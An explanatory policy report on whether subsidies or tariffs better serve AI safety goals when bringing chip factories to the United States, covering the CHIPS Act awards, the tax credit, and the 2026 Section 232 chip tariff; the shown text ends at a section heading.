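# Tariffs or Subsidies for Bringing Chip Factories Home: Which Better Serves AI Safety

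## Chip factories, AI safety goals and the two policy tools

Onshoring means moving production into a country, and in chip policy it usually means bringing chip factories to the United States. American firms dominated the industry through the 1970s. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) reports that the country's share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% by 2020 as manufacturing shifted toward East Asia. A government that wants the factories back has two main tools: subsidies, which pay firms to build at home, and tariffs, which tax chips from abroad.

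People usually compare tariffs and subsidies on cost, output and jobs. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, adds other considerations. Developers train the most capable systems on tens of thousands of specialized chips at a time, and very few factories can make those chips. Moving these factories may change who can track the chips, who can withhold them, and how hard rivals compete for them.

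### One chip, from design to data center

NVIDIA, based in Santa Clara, California, designs and sells the GB300, an AI processor for data centers, but other companies manufacture it. The industry calls a company like NVIDIA fabless because it has no fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. AMD and Broadcom, which also design AI chips, are American too, as are Cadence and Synopsys, two of the three firms that dominate chip-design software.

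The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. NVIDIA uses Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. The foundry builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is cut into many chips. Engineers label each generation of the process in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer measures any feature of the chip. Chips made with the newest processes, including AI chips, are called leading-edge chips, and those made with older processes, such as the chip that controls a car window, are called mature chips.

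Few firms can make leading-edge chips. Bown and Wang put the cost of a new fab at about $20 billion, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Experience matters as much as equipment, because a new production line turns out many defective chips and the share of good ones rises as engineers find out what goes wrong. Economists call the resulting fall in unit cost learning by doing, and it favors firms that started earlier. At the start of this decade, TSMC made 92% of the world's chips on processes below 10 nm, and Samsung made the other 8%.

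Some of that work now happens in the United States. TSMC has made 4 nm chips in volume at its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, July 2026) relays a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that the first GB300 processors had come off that line.

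AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea took about 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung about 33% and the American firm Micron about 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*. Bernstein estimated these figures from South Korean export statistics, region by region, without access to the companies' books, so an outsider can learn a fair amount about this trade from customs data alone.

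Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory in one unit. Simpler packaging was among the first parts of the chip industry to leave the United States, when Fairchild Semiconductor set up in Hong Kong in the 1960s. NVIDIA relies on a technique called CoWoS, and TSMC does this work mostly in Taiwan, so the GB300 processors from Arizona had to be flown there for packaging. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. TSMC began early construction work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) also names the packaging firms Amkor and SPIL as partners in its American production, which the company expected to increase over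 the following year.

Server makers then assemble the packaged chips into racks. Taiwan's Foxconn (also called Hon Hai) has a plant for GB300 servers in Houston, and Wistron, also Taiwanese, has an assembly line in Dallas, but much of this work still happens in Asia or Mexico. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, call assembly the hardest part of the supply chain to trace, because a server contains thousands of parts from many suppliers. In its February 2026 annual filing, NVIDIA described its whole supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia" but expanding into the United States and Latin America.

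The United States is strong again at the end of the chain, in data centers and cloud computing. Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy, put roughly half of the world's data center capacity in the United States and a substantial part of the rest in China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the global cloud market, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from firms like these. A chip's first buyer is often not its final user, so the buyer's address is a poor guide to where the chip ends up. In its *Segment Information* for the 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

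### What a subsidy and a tariff do

Both tools are meant to close the cost gap between American and foreign fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, estimated in 2020 that a fab cost 30% more to run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and up to 50% more than in China. It attributed 40 to 70% of the difference to more generous foreign subsidies. Bown and Wang, who cite the estimate, warn that the association is not neutral, but few people dispute that a gap exists.

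A subsidy closes the gap with public money. The government can give a firm a grant or an investment tax credit, which cuts the firm's tax by a share of what it invests. For a $20 billion fab, a 25% credit would be worth $5 billion. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories and created a 25% credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. The Act's grants come with conditions, called guardrails, that limit how far a recipient may expand in China and other countries of concern.

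A tariff closes the gap by making the foreign product more expensive. Suppose an imported AI chip costs $30,000 and an equivalent American one costs $35,000, so buyers choose the import. With a 25% tariff, the importer owes customs $7,500 and the foreign chip costs $37,500. Buyers then choose the American chip and pay $5,000 more than before. A subsidy that lowered the American chip's price to $30,000 would have led to the same sale, but taxpayers would have paid for it instead of the buyer.

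American chip tariffs mostly rest on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Tariffs can also serve purposes other than onshoring. For example, the United States applies a 25% tariff to certain NVIDIA chips that stop there for inspection on their way to China. When the aim is onshoring, governments often include a tariff offset, which gives relief to firms that invest in production in the taxing country. A tariff with an offset works partly like a subsidy, because firms that build receive something of value from the state.

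Chips complicate both tariffs and subsidies in ways that steel, for example, does not. The GB300 processor made in Phoenix is packaged abroad and then imported, so a tariff on imported chips could apply to an American-made processor, depending on how customs officials determine the package's country of origin. Factories also respond slowly to either policy. TSMC finished the building for its second Phoenix fab in 2025 but expects volume production there only in the second half of 2027, because it still has to install the equipment and get the line working reliably, and customers have to test their designs on it.

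### Why AI safety researchers care about chips

The standard argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", plus skilled people to combine them. Sastry and his co-authors argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control, because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

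Training a leading model is detectable because it takes a building full of chips. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the data centers that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and power connections. A satellite image can show a data center but not what runs inside it, so the authorities would need reports from the owner to learn that.

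Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Once data and algorithms are public, however, anyone can copy them for almost nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Officials can measure compute in a way they can't measure talent, because they can count chips and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Compute also comes from very few firms. Besides TSMC and ASML, the paper points to NVIDIA, which had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. New suppliers can't appear quickly, because the machines and know-how took decades to develop. A rule that binds a handful of companies therefore reaches nearly all of the world's AI chips.

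Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and give no high rating to data, algorithms or talent. They acknowledge three things that could weaken the case. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and strict controls give the people they target a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

Onshoring affects some of these properties more than others. A chip made in Phoenix uses as much electricity as the same chip made in Taiwan, and it is just as easy to count or unplug. But onshoring changes which government has legal power over the factory. It may also increase the number of firms if public support brings in new chipmakers, though a TSMC fab in Arizona doesn't add one.

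Some researchers want governments to do much more than monitor chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. The paper calls for governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, which would rely heavily on control over specialized chips. But people who don't share this forecast and worry only about terrorists or a military crisis also have reason to want chips monitored, as Barnett and Scher argue.

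### Three goals and how to test them

The most basic of the three safety goals is compute oversight, the ability of public authorities to know where large numbers of AI chips are and what they are used for. A policy serves this goal if it helps officials find out, for example, how many AI chips a plant shipped last quarter and which data centers now hold them.

Export controls are rules that forbid sales of chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for them. Since 2022, the United States has required licenses for sales of NVIDIA's most powerful AI chips to China. The fewer controlled chips that reach prohibited buyers through smuggling or middlemen, the better the controls are working.

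The last goal concerns race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and take less care because others may get ahead. The test is whether a policy raises or lowers that pressure, and it is the hardest to apply because pressure can't be counted the way chips can. Signs of rising pressure include a rival government responding with a bigger chip program of its own, or developers cutting safety testing short to keep up.

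A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Barnett and Scher consider a future in which the US government runs a single national project to build advanced AI and keeps the technology to itself. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, because little of the technology leaks out. But they rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, because the project is part of an arms race. Chip policy has a smaller version of this problem, because measures that keep chips in American hands may also convince China that it has to race.

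Export controls can also work against oversight. NVIDIA told investors that its exclusion from China's data center market had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in making this argument, but Sastry and colleagues, who don't sell chips, also list this kind of split between chip ecosystems among the risks of governing compute. If China ends up with a complete supply chain of its own, American officials will have no way to count or withhold the chips it produces.

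US officials chose these tools mostly for reasons other than AI safety. Bown and Wang trace the current policy to worries about China's ambitions in chips and about the concentration of advanced production in Taiwan, which became more vivid when the 2021 chip shortage shut down car factories. Officials present the results mainly in terms of jobs and investment. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a trade deal with Taiwan for TSMC's latest expansion and tallies the dollars and plants, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* emphasizes employment and the companies the state has attracted. Any benefit to AI safety from subsidies and tariffs is therefore mostly a side effect. The guardrails come closest to an exception, because they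 restrict what a subsidized firm may build in China, but they provide no information about where chips made in Arizona end up.

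## How subsidies bring chip factories to a country

A chip factory costs more to build and to run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The company pays the extra construction cost once and the extra operating cost every year. A subsidy brings the factory to the United States if the company calculates that the money covers both.

### Five ways to pay

Grants and investment tax credits lower the cost of building a factory, but they don't increase when wages or electricity bills rise. SEMI, a trade group for chip equipment makers, notes that the American credit is refundable, so a company that owes no tax still receives the cash.

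A loan helps much less than its headline amount suggests because the firm has to pay it back. If the government lends $5 billion at two percentage points below what a bank would charge, the firm saves $100 million a year in interest. The government can also take an equity stake by buying new shares in the firm. This gives the firm money for construction with no interest to pay, but its existing shareholders own less of it. If the government pays the full market price, the purchase includes no subsidy and mainly helps a firm that would struggle to raise the money elsewhere.

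A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy a set number of chips at a set price. A half-empty fab costs nearly as much to run as a full one, so guaranteed orders spread the cost over more chips. A price above the market rate can also cover the extra running cost each year, though the guarantee doesn't directly lower the cost of building or running the fab. Grants, credits, loans and share purchases usually help with running costs only if the government overpays for construction.

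The CHIPS Act program offers direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. The law also lets the US Department of Commerce pay "reasonable costs" of operating a fab, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), but the department ties most payments to construction, equipment and initial production.

### A $20 billion fab

Suppose a company builds a $20 billion fab and receives a 10% grant and a 35% tax credit. The grant is worth $2 billion. If the whole cost qualifies, the credit is worth $7 billion, and the company pays the remaining $11 billion. Under the old 25% credit it would have paid $13 billion, so the higher rate saves it $2 billion, as much as the grant.

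Suppose the same fab would cost $15 billion to build in Taiwan and $500 million a year less to run. (Both numbers are invented.) The $9 billion subsidy covers the $5 billion construction gap, and the remaining $4 billion covers eight years of higher running costs if we ignore interest. After that, the company is worse off than it would have been in Taiwan. It will probably keep the American fab open anyway, because closing it wouldn't recover the construction money. But without a new American subsidy, Taiwan will be the cheaper choice for its next fab, unless experience has narrowed the gap enough.

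The example overstates the subsidy's value in a few ways. Land doesn't qualify for the credit, and the company gets the credit only after it has spent the money and put the equipment into service. TSMC has filed for a $22.6 billion fab campus in Texas, and $14 billion of that is for tools and equipment, most of it budgeted for 2030, according to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. A company on that schedule would have to finance most of the project for years before it received most of its credit. Grants and credits also don't supply trained workers, permits or customers, and a lack of each has delayed American fabs since 2022.

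### What the CHIPS Act paid for

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and the Commerce Department announced the first final award 25 months later. It announced the next 18 between mid-November 2024 and January 17, 2025, after the presidential election and before the inauguration.

TSMC received the largest award, up to $11.6 billion including loans. Intel was to get $7.9 billion, Micron $6.4 billion after a later increase, and Samsung $4.7 billion. Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which make mostly mature chips, got about $1.6 billion each, and SK Hynix got just under $1 billion. About 59% of the funding went to leading-edge processors and other logic chips, 20% to leading-edge memory, and 10% to older generations of chips.

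The department pays in installments as each project reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank silicon wafers, had received $200 million of its $406 million award by August 2025, a few months after it opened a $3.5 billion plant in Sherman, Texas, according to The Star's *GlobalWafers has received $200 million from CHIPS Act for US projects* (2025).

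*Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three dates in these contracts. A company can miss the anticipated completion date without losing money. If it misses the due date, it loses the installment tied to it. If it fails to finish the whole project by the clawback date, the government may demand back what it has already paid. As of April 2026, the companies had met every due date, though some milestones were behind the anticipated schedule. The department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding.

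The Trump administration inherited these contracts. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress to get rid of the Act and called tariffs a better incentive. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that awards should be 4% of a project's cost or less. Only 2 of the first 40 projects had received 5% or less, and Samsung's award came to 12.8%. Even so, the Congressional Research Service found no award that the Commerce Department had publicly cut or withdrawn by July 2026. TSMC's and Micron's awards fell below 4% of project costs because the companies promised to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million.

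Companies that had only preliminary agreements did worse. In June 2026, twelve of them still had no final award, and GAO lists final awards to two of those, Bosch and Powerex, by mid-July. The largest preliminary agreement still open was with Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, for $750 million.

### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel is the only American company that has tried to keep up with TSMC in leading-edge processors, and its subsidy award changed the most. In August 2025, the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in exchange for 9.9% of the company, which valued Intel at about $90 billion. Of that money, $5.7 billion was left from the original award and $3.2 billion came from a military chip program.

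Before the deal, Intel was paid only after reaching construction and production milestones. The new agreement dropped the milestones Intel hadn't yet reached. According to GAO, the department now treats Intel's projects as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion, the full amount of the award, on eligible costs. So the government gave up its say over which fabs the company finishes and when, and became a part owner of Intel instead.

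The government kept a say in one decision, whether Intel sells its factories. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer described this as a way to deter Intel from selling the factories. Some analysts welcomed the idea of a national champion, while others expected favoritism and inefficiency. Intel warned investors that courts, Congress or a later administration could void the deal.

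The department has since taken shares in other companies. USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes minerals for magnets, gave the government equity worth $277 million for $277 million in funding. On those figures, the government paid full price for its shares, so the direct funding does little to offset the higher cost of an American site. Taxpayers get something back, but the company has less reason to move than it would with a grant.

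### The tax credit and its deadline

The grants are nearly all committed. GAO counts about $31.7 billion in direct funding awarded to 24 companies for 49 projects, and the program's last appropriation was for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Support for new fabs now comes mainly from the tax credit, which has no overall spending limit and which companies do not have to compete for.

Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 for equipment and buildings that enter service after the end of that year, but kept the rule that projects get no credit unless construction begins by December 31, 2026. As Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains, the higher rate depends on when a fab starts operating. A company that broke ground in 2023 could therefore collect the extra ten percentage points for a fab it had already decided to build.

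As of early December 2026, Congress has not extended the credit. The chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee called for an extension in August, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend it for five more years, which went to that committee, according to 박 (2026), *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. The obvious place to attach an extension is the year-end package of spending and defense bills, which Senate leaders were still negotiating on December 3, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The majority leader, John Thune, named the defense and farm bills as parts of the package.

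The deadline also gives companies a reason to start building now. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Tech Titans Eye Semiconductor, Computer Project Starts* counted more than $55 billion in American chip and computer projects due to begin construction in the last quarter of 2026. Some of these companies may be rushing to qualify for the credit. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to run until 2032 and argues that a long guarantee matters more than a high rate, because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years.

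### What exists, and what would have existed anyway

Companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 states since the CHIPS Act, worth over $825 billion, but much less is running. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that GAO had found one of the 40 funded projects complete. TSMC's first Phoenix fab is in volume production. Micron began work on its New York site in January 2026 and expects to open the first fab there in 2030. SK Hynix has broken ground on an AI memory plant in Indiana. The last of the funded projects is expected to be finished in October 2033.

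*US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that supports the tax credit, cites a forecast that the United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. The forecast depends on companies finishing fabs that they can still delay.

It is harder to say how much of this the subsidies caused. Several projects predate the Act. Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, nine months before the Act passed, and GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021. These dates don't show that the companies would have built anyway, because companies that expect a subsidy have reason to announce early and then wait for the money. Local reporters found in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the Act before submitting construction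 plans, and TSMC cited uncertainty over its award, among other reasons, when it delayed its second Arizona fab.

The best statistical evidence concerns jobs. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) compares employment before and after the Act in counties with and without chip plants. It estimates that the Act added 110 or 180 chip jobs per affected county, depending on the comparison. The estimated national gain is about 15,000 to 16,000 chip jobs, plus 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related sectors. Verhoogen told Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway".

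The study supports the claim that the subsidies had some effect, but it doesn't show what fraction of the new fabs are due to them, and most of those fabs hadn't opened when the economists did their work. Hiring picked up from June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law. The economists attribute this to companies acting in anticipation. But 2021 was also the year of the chip shortage, so a county with a chip plant would probably have hired more people that year even without the bill.

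The fraction greatly affects the cost. If ten fabs like the one above each receive a $9 billion subsidy and four would have been built anyway, the public pays $90 billion for six additional fabs, or $15 billion each. Officials have considered this problem unevenly, judging by GAO's lists of selection criteria. For materials and equipment projects, the department weighs how much a project needs the incentive to be viable in the United States. The six criteria for chip fabs, which received most of the money, include no such test. The tax credit doesn't include one either, and its 2025 increase was the clearest windfall because it raised the payment on fabs already under construction.

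### Other objections

Many economists worry that officials will choose projects for political reasons, and the program gives them some reason to. Of the nine projects the department added between August 2025 and July 2026, seven produce materials, including rare earth magnets and refined metals, and only two involve making or packaging chips. The usual reply is to rely on the tax credit, which any eligible builder can claim without an official's approval. That removes most of the favoritism, but the government can then no longer prefer an AI chip fab to a plant for car chips.

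A more practical complaint is that subsidized fabs have been delayed. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. It said in July 2025 that it might cancel the project without new customers, but it was still building in June 2026. Micron's first New York fab slipped by about two years, which the county government attributed to shortages of labor and supplies. A 2024 law exempted some subsidized fabs from federal environmental review, but Micron still needed one because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands.

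Congress passed a broader permitting law in December 2026, and the technology trade group ITI expects it to speed up American construction (Washington 2026, *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness*). The labor shortage may be harder to fix. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected in 2023 that 67,000 chip jobs would go unfilled by 2030, and a newer report puts the shortage near 157,000 (Hsiao 2026, *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000*). About 1% of the first CHIPS awards went to dedicated workforce programs.

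The cost to taxpayers is uncertain, because nobody knows how much companies will build. If all $825 billion of announced investment qualified for the 35% credit, the credit would cost about $289 billion, more than seven times the grant fund. The real figure will be much lower, since companies don't build everything they announce and some spending doesn't qualify. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston about the county around Phoenix, finds that the federal cost per added job is high compared with ordinary stimulus spending. It attributes this to the Act's main aim, a secure supply of chips. For AI safety, too, the relevant cost is what the public pays for each additional AI chip fab in the United States, not for each added job.

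Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and wants Congress to let it lapse. The objection has some force in a boom, since companies don't usually need public money to build for a market where global sales in March 2026 were 79.2% higher than a year earlier. But strong demand doesn't determine where companies build, which is what the subsidy is meant to influence, and other governments offer money too.

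If many governments subsidize fabs at once, they may end up with too many. Gelsinger uses flat-panel displays to argue for American subsidies, but the example also shows how subsidized capacity can reduce other producers' profits. China made almost no flat panels in 2004. After heavy state funding, it had 72% of the LCD market by 2024, while Samsung and LG gave up on LCDs.

Chips are scarce for now. Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Memory makers reportedly cut output of storage chips because of a glut in early 2025, and a year later an industry executive expected a memory shortage to last through 2027. Building a fab takes longer than the memory market took to go from glut to shortage, so nobody can say whether a fab that breaks ground in 2026 will open during a shortage.

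### Conditions

Because a grant is a contract, the government can attach conditions beyond building a factory. The CHIPS awards required companies to commit to training workers and investing in local communities, and they limit recipients' expansion in China. Recipients of more than $150 million must share profits with the government if they earn well above their own projections. In principle, the Commerce Department could also require a subsidized fab to report how many AI chips it ships and to whom.

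Officials can't negotiate conditions for the tax credit fab by fab, because a company that meets the legal definition is entitled to the money. Congress can write conditions into the law, however. For example, if the tax authorities pay a company too much, it owes the excess plus 20% unless it can show reasonable cause, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26 Internal Revenue Code*.

Contract terms also last only as long as both sides want to keep them. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the department amended its agreements with 14 companies, and some amendments removed a requirement to provide childcare for workers. The government has the most bargaining power before it signs, and it keeps some while installments remain unpaid. In April 2026, it still owed more than half of the direct funding, so it could press most recipients for new terms. It has much less to withhold from Intel, which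 no longer has to finish a particular fab to be paid.

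## How tariffs bring chip factories to a country

A subsidy pays a chipmaker while it is building a fab, but a tariff gives it nothing until the fab has chips to sell. From then on, the company can charge more in the country with the tariff for as long as it lasts, so chipmakers deciding where to build have to guess what the rate will be several years later.

### From a higher import price to a new fab

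Orders move to domestic fabs only if the tariff is larger than the cost gap. In the earlier example, a 25% tariff made buyers switch from a $30,000 imported chip to a $35,000 American one. A 10% tariff would have raised the import's price only to $33,000, so buyers would have kept importing and paid the extra $3,000 per chip.

Buyers also can't switch to domestic chips unless someone is making them, and most of TSMC's planned American fabs aren't open yet. If the United States put a tariff on all AI processors today, buyers would find little spare American capacity, so for a few years the tariff would mostly raise their costs.

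A tariff helps with a fab's running costs, which most grants don't. The $20 billion fab from the last section cost $5 billion more to build than a Taiwanese one and costs $500 million a year more to run. If its chips would sell for $5 billion a year at world prices and all of them go to American buyers, a 25% tariff would make those buyers pay $6.25 billion for the same chips from abroad, so the company could charge up to that amount. The extra $1.25 billion a year would cover the higher running costs and leave $750 million, which would pay off the construction gap in just under seven years.

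If half of the chips go to customers abroad, the extra income drops to $625 million a year. After running costs, $125 million remains, and paying off the construction gap takes 40 years. An American tariff doesn't raise prices in other countries, and much of the world's electronics assembly is in Asia, so this seriously limits how much the tariff helps a fab that sells to device makers.

Buyers bear much of the cost while domestic fabs are being built. The importer owes the duty when the goods clear customs, and can then raise its own prices, accept a smaller profit or ask the foreign supplier for a discount. Suppliers have little reason to give discounts during a shortage, because other customers will pay full price. Most of a tariff on AI chips would therefore probably fall on cloud companies and their customers. They would keep paying after domestic fabs opened, either in duty or in higher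 prices for American chips. The government would collect the duty, but the extra money paid for American chips would go to domestic chipmakers, much as a subsidy would, without appearing in a budget.

### Chips inside other goods

Americans import most of their chips inside phones, computers, cars and other finished goods. A tariff on bare chips doesn't cover those chips, and it can push assembly work abroad. Suppose a company in Texas imports a $30,000 processor and builds it into a server. With a 25% tariff on bare chips, it pays $7,500 that a competitor in Mexico avoids by shipping finished servers to the US. The Texas company could avoid the tariff by moving its assembly line to Mexico.

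A government can close this loophole by taxing finished goods as well. If it taxes the whole value of a server, buyers also pay duty on the case and the fans. If it taxes only the chips inside, customs officials have to know which chips each product contains and where they come from, which is especially hard to trace in a server.

### Threatening a tariff

A government can also attract chip factories by threatening a tariff. Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips a year to American buyers and sees a 40% chance of a 25% tariff. The expected duty is $1 billion a year, so promising to build in the United States may be worthwhile if it secures an exemption. While the tariff is only a threat, nobody pays it, and American server makers can still buy chips at the lower price.

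A company facing a tariff threat can announce a fab quickly but build it slowly. Buyers may also stock up on imports before the tariff starts, which delays their need for domestic chips. If officials threaten a tariff for years without imposing it, companies will stop believing them. Imposing the tariff restores credibility but gives up some of the government's bargaining power, because officials can then offer companies only relief from a cost they already know.

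### The January 2026 proclamation

Under Section 232, the Commerce Department has to investigate whether imports threaten national security before the president can act. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, the government doesn't need to show that foreign producers closed their markets or injured American companies. The department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and sent the president a report in December, but it hasn't published the report.

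President Trump's Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), reports that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The proclamation, issued on January 14, imposed a 25% tariff that took effect the next day.

The tariff applies to logic chips, which do calculations, and to certain computer units and parts that contain them. A chip is covered only if its performance falls in one of two narrow bands. The main measure, total processing performance, comes from the export control rules. It equals a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

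| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip in this band |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | NVIDIA H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* cites these two chips as examples. Both bands have an upper limit, and NVIDIA's newer data center processors, including the GB300, are too fast for either band, so the proclamation puts no tariff on them.

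Even an H200 is usually exempt from the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for use in American data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industrial equipment and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add other uses. Importers claim an exemption by declaring the intended use, but White & Case found no instructions on what proof they need. The tariff mainly applies to chips that enter the country for testing on their way to China, and the firm thinks it was designed to collect the 25% fee that Trump wanted on sales of those chips.

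The US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected almost no duty on them, according to Hsiao's (2026) report for the trade paper DIGITIMES, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% duty on all of it would have come to nearly $36 billion, almost as much as the $39 billion set aside for CHIPS Act grants. Hsiao attributes the low duties to the data center exemption. The tariff's bands probably matter at least as much, since the newest processors fall outside them and don't need an exemption. Either way, a company that makes AI processors in Arizona gets almost no price advantage from the tariff now in force.

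### The second phase

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recommended a second phase of broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate after trade negotiations ended. He also recommended a tariff offset for companies that invest in American chip production or parts of its supply chain. In the proclamation, Trump wrote only that he "may consider" such tariffs, depending on how the negotiations went. He asked Lutnick for an update on data center chips by July 1 to help him decide whether to change the existing tariff. By late August, the administration had published neither the update nor any details of the offset, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026).

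Lutnick told CNBC on September 2 that new chip tariffs were coming. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) quotes his summary: "If you build here, you don't pay". He compared the plan to the administration's drug tariffs, which give relief to companies that make innovative medicines in the United States. He didn't announce a rate, a start date or a list of products.

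It is also unclear what a company would have to do to qualify for an exemption. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes one for companies that "commit to U.S. manufacturing", while the Taipei Times refers to companies that manufacture chips in the U.S. Because a fab takes years to build, a company could meet the first condition long before the second.

Lutnick claimed in the same interview that the United States made less than 2% of the world's chips when Trump took office, is heading toward 40% and could reach 50% by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Lutnick's department put the American share of chipmaking capacity at just under 10% in 2024, so the 2% figure probably refers to leading-edge chips. Even for those, his prediction is far above the forecast of a 28% American share of advanced logic capacity by 2032.

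After attending a groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Phoenix on December 4, 2026, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. He had suggested the same figure for chips in August 2025. As of December 6, 2026, his administration has not issued the second phase, and the 25% duty on the two narrow bands is still the only Section 232 tariff on chips.

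The US Trade Representative, who runs American trade negotiations, has meanwhile proposed duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods under a different law, Section 301. In the notice, the Trade Representative criticizes South Korea's dominance in memory chips, where two companies hold more than 70% of the global market for DRAM, the working memory in computers. But the new duties exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. The Section 232 tariff currently applies to logic chips, not memory, so Korean memory chips would face neither duty.

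### The deal with Taiwan

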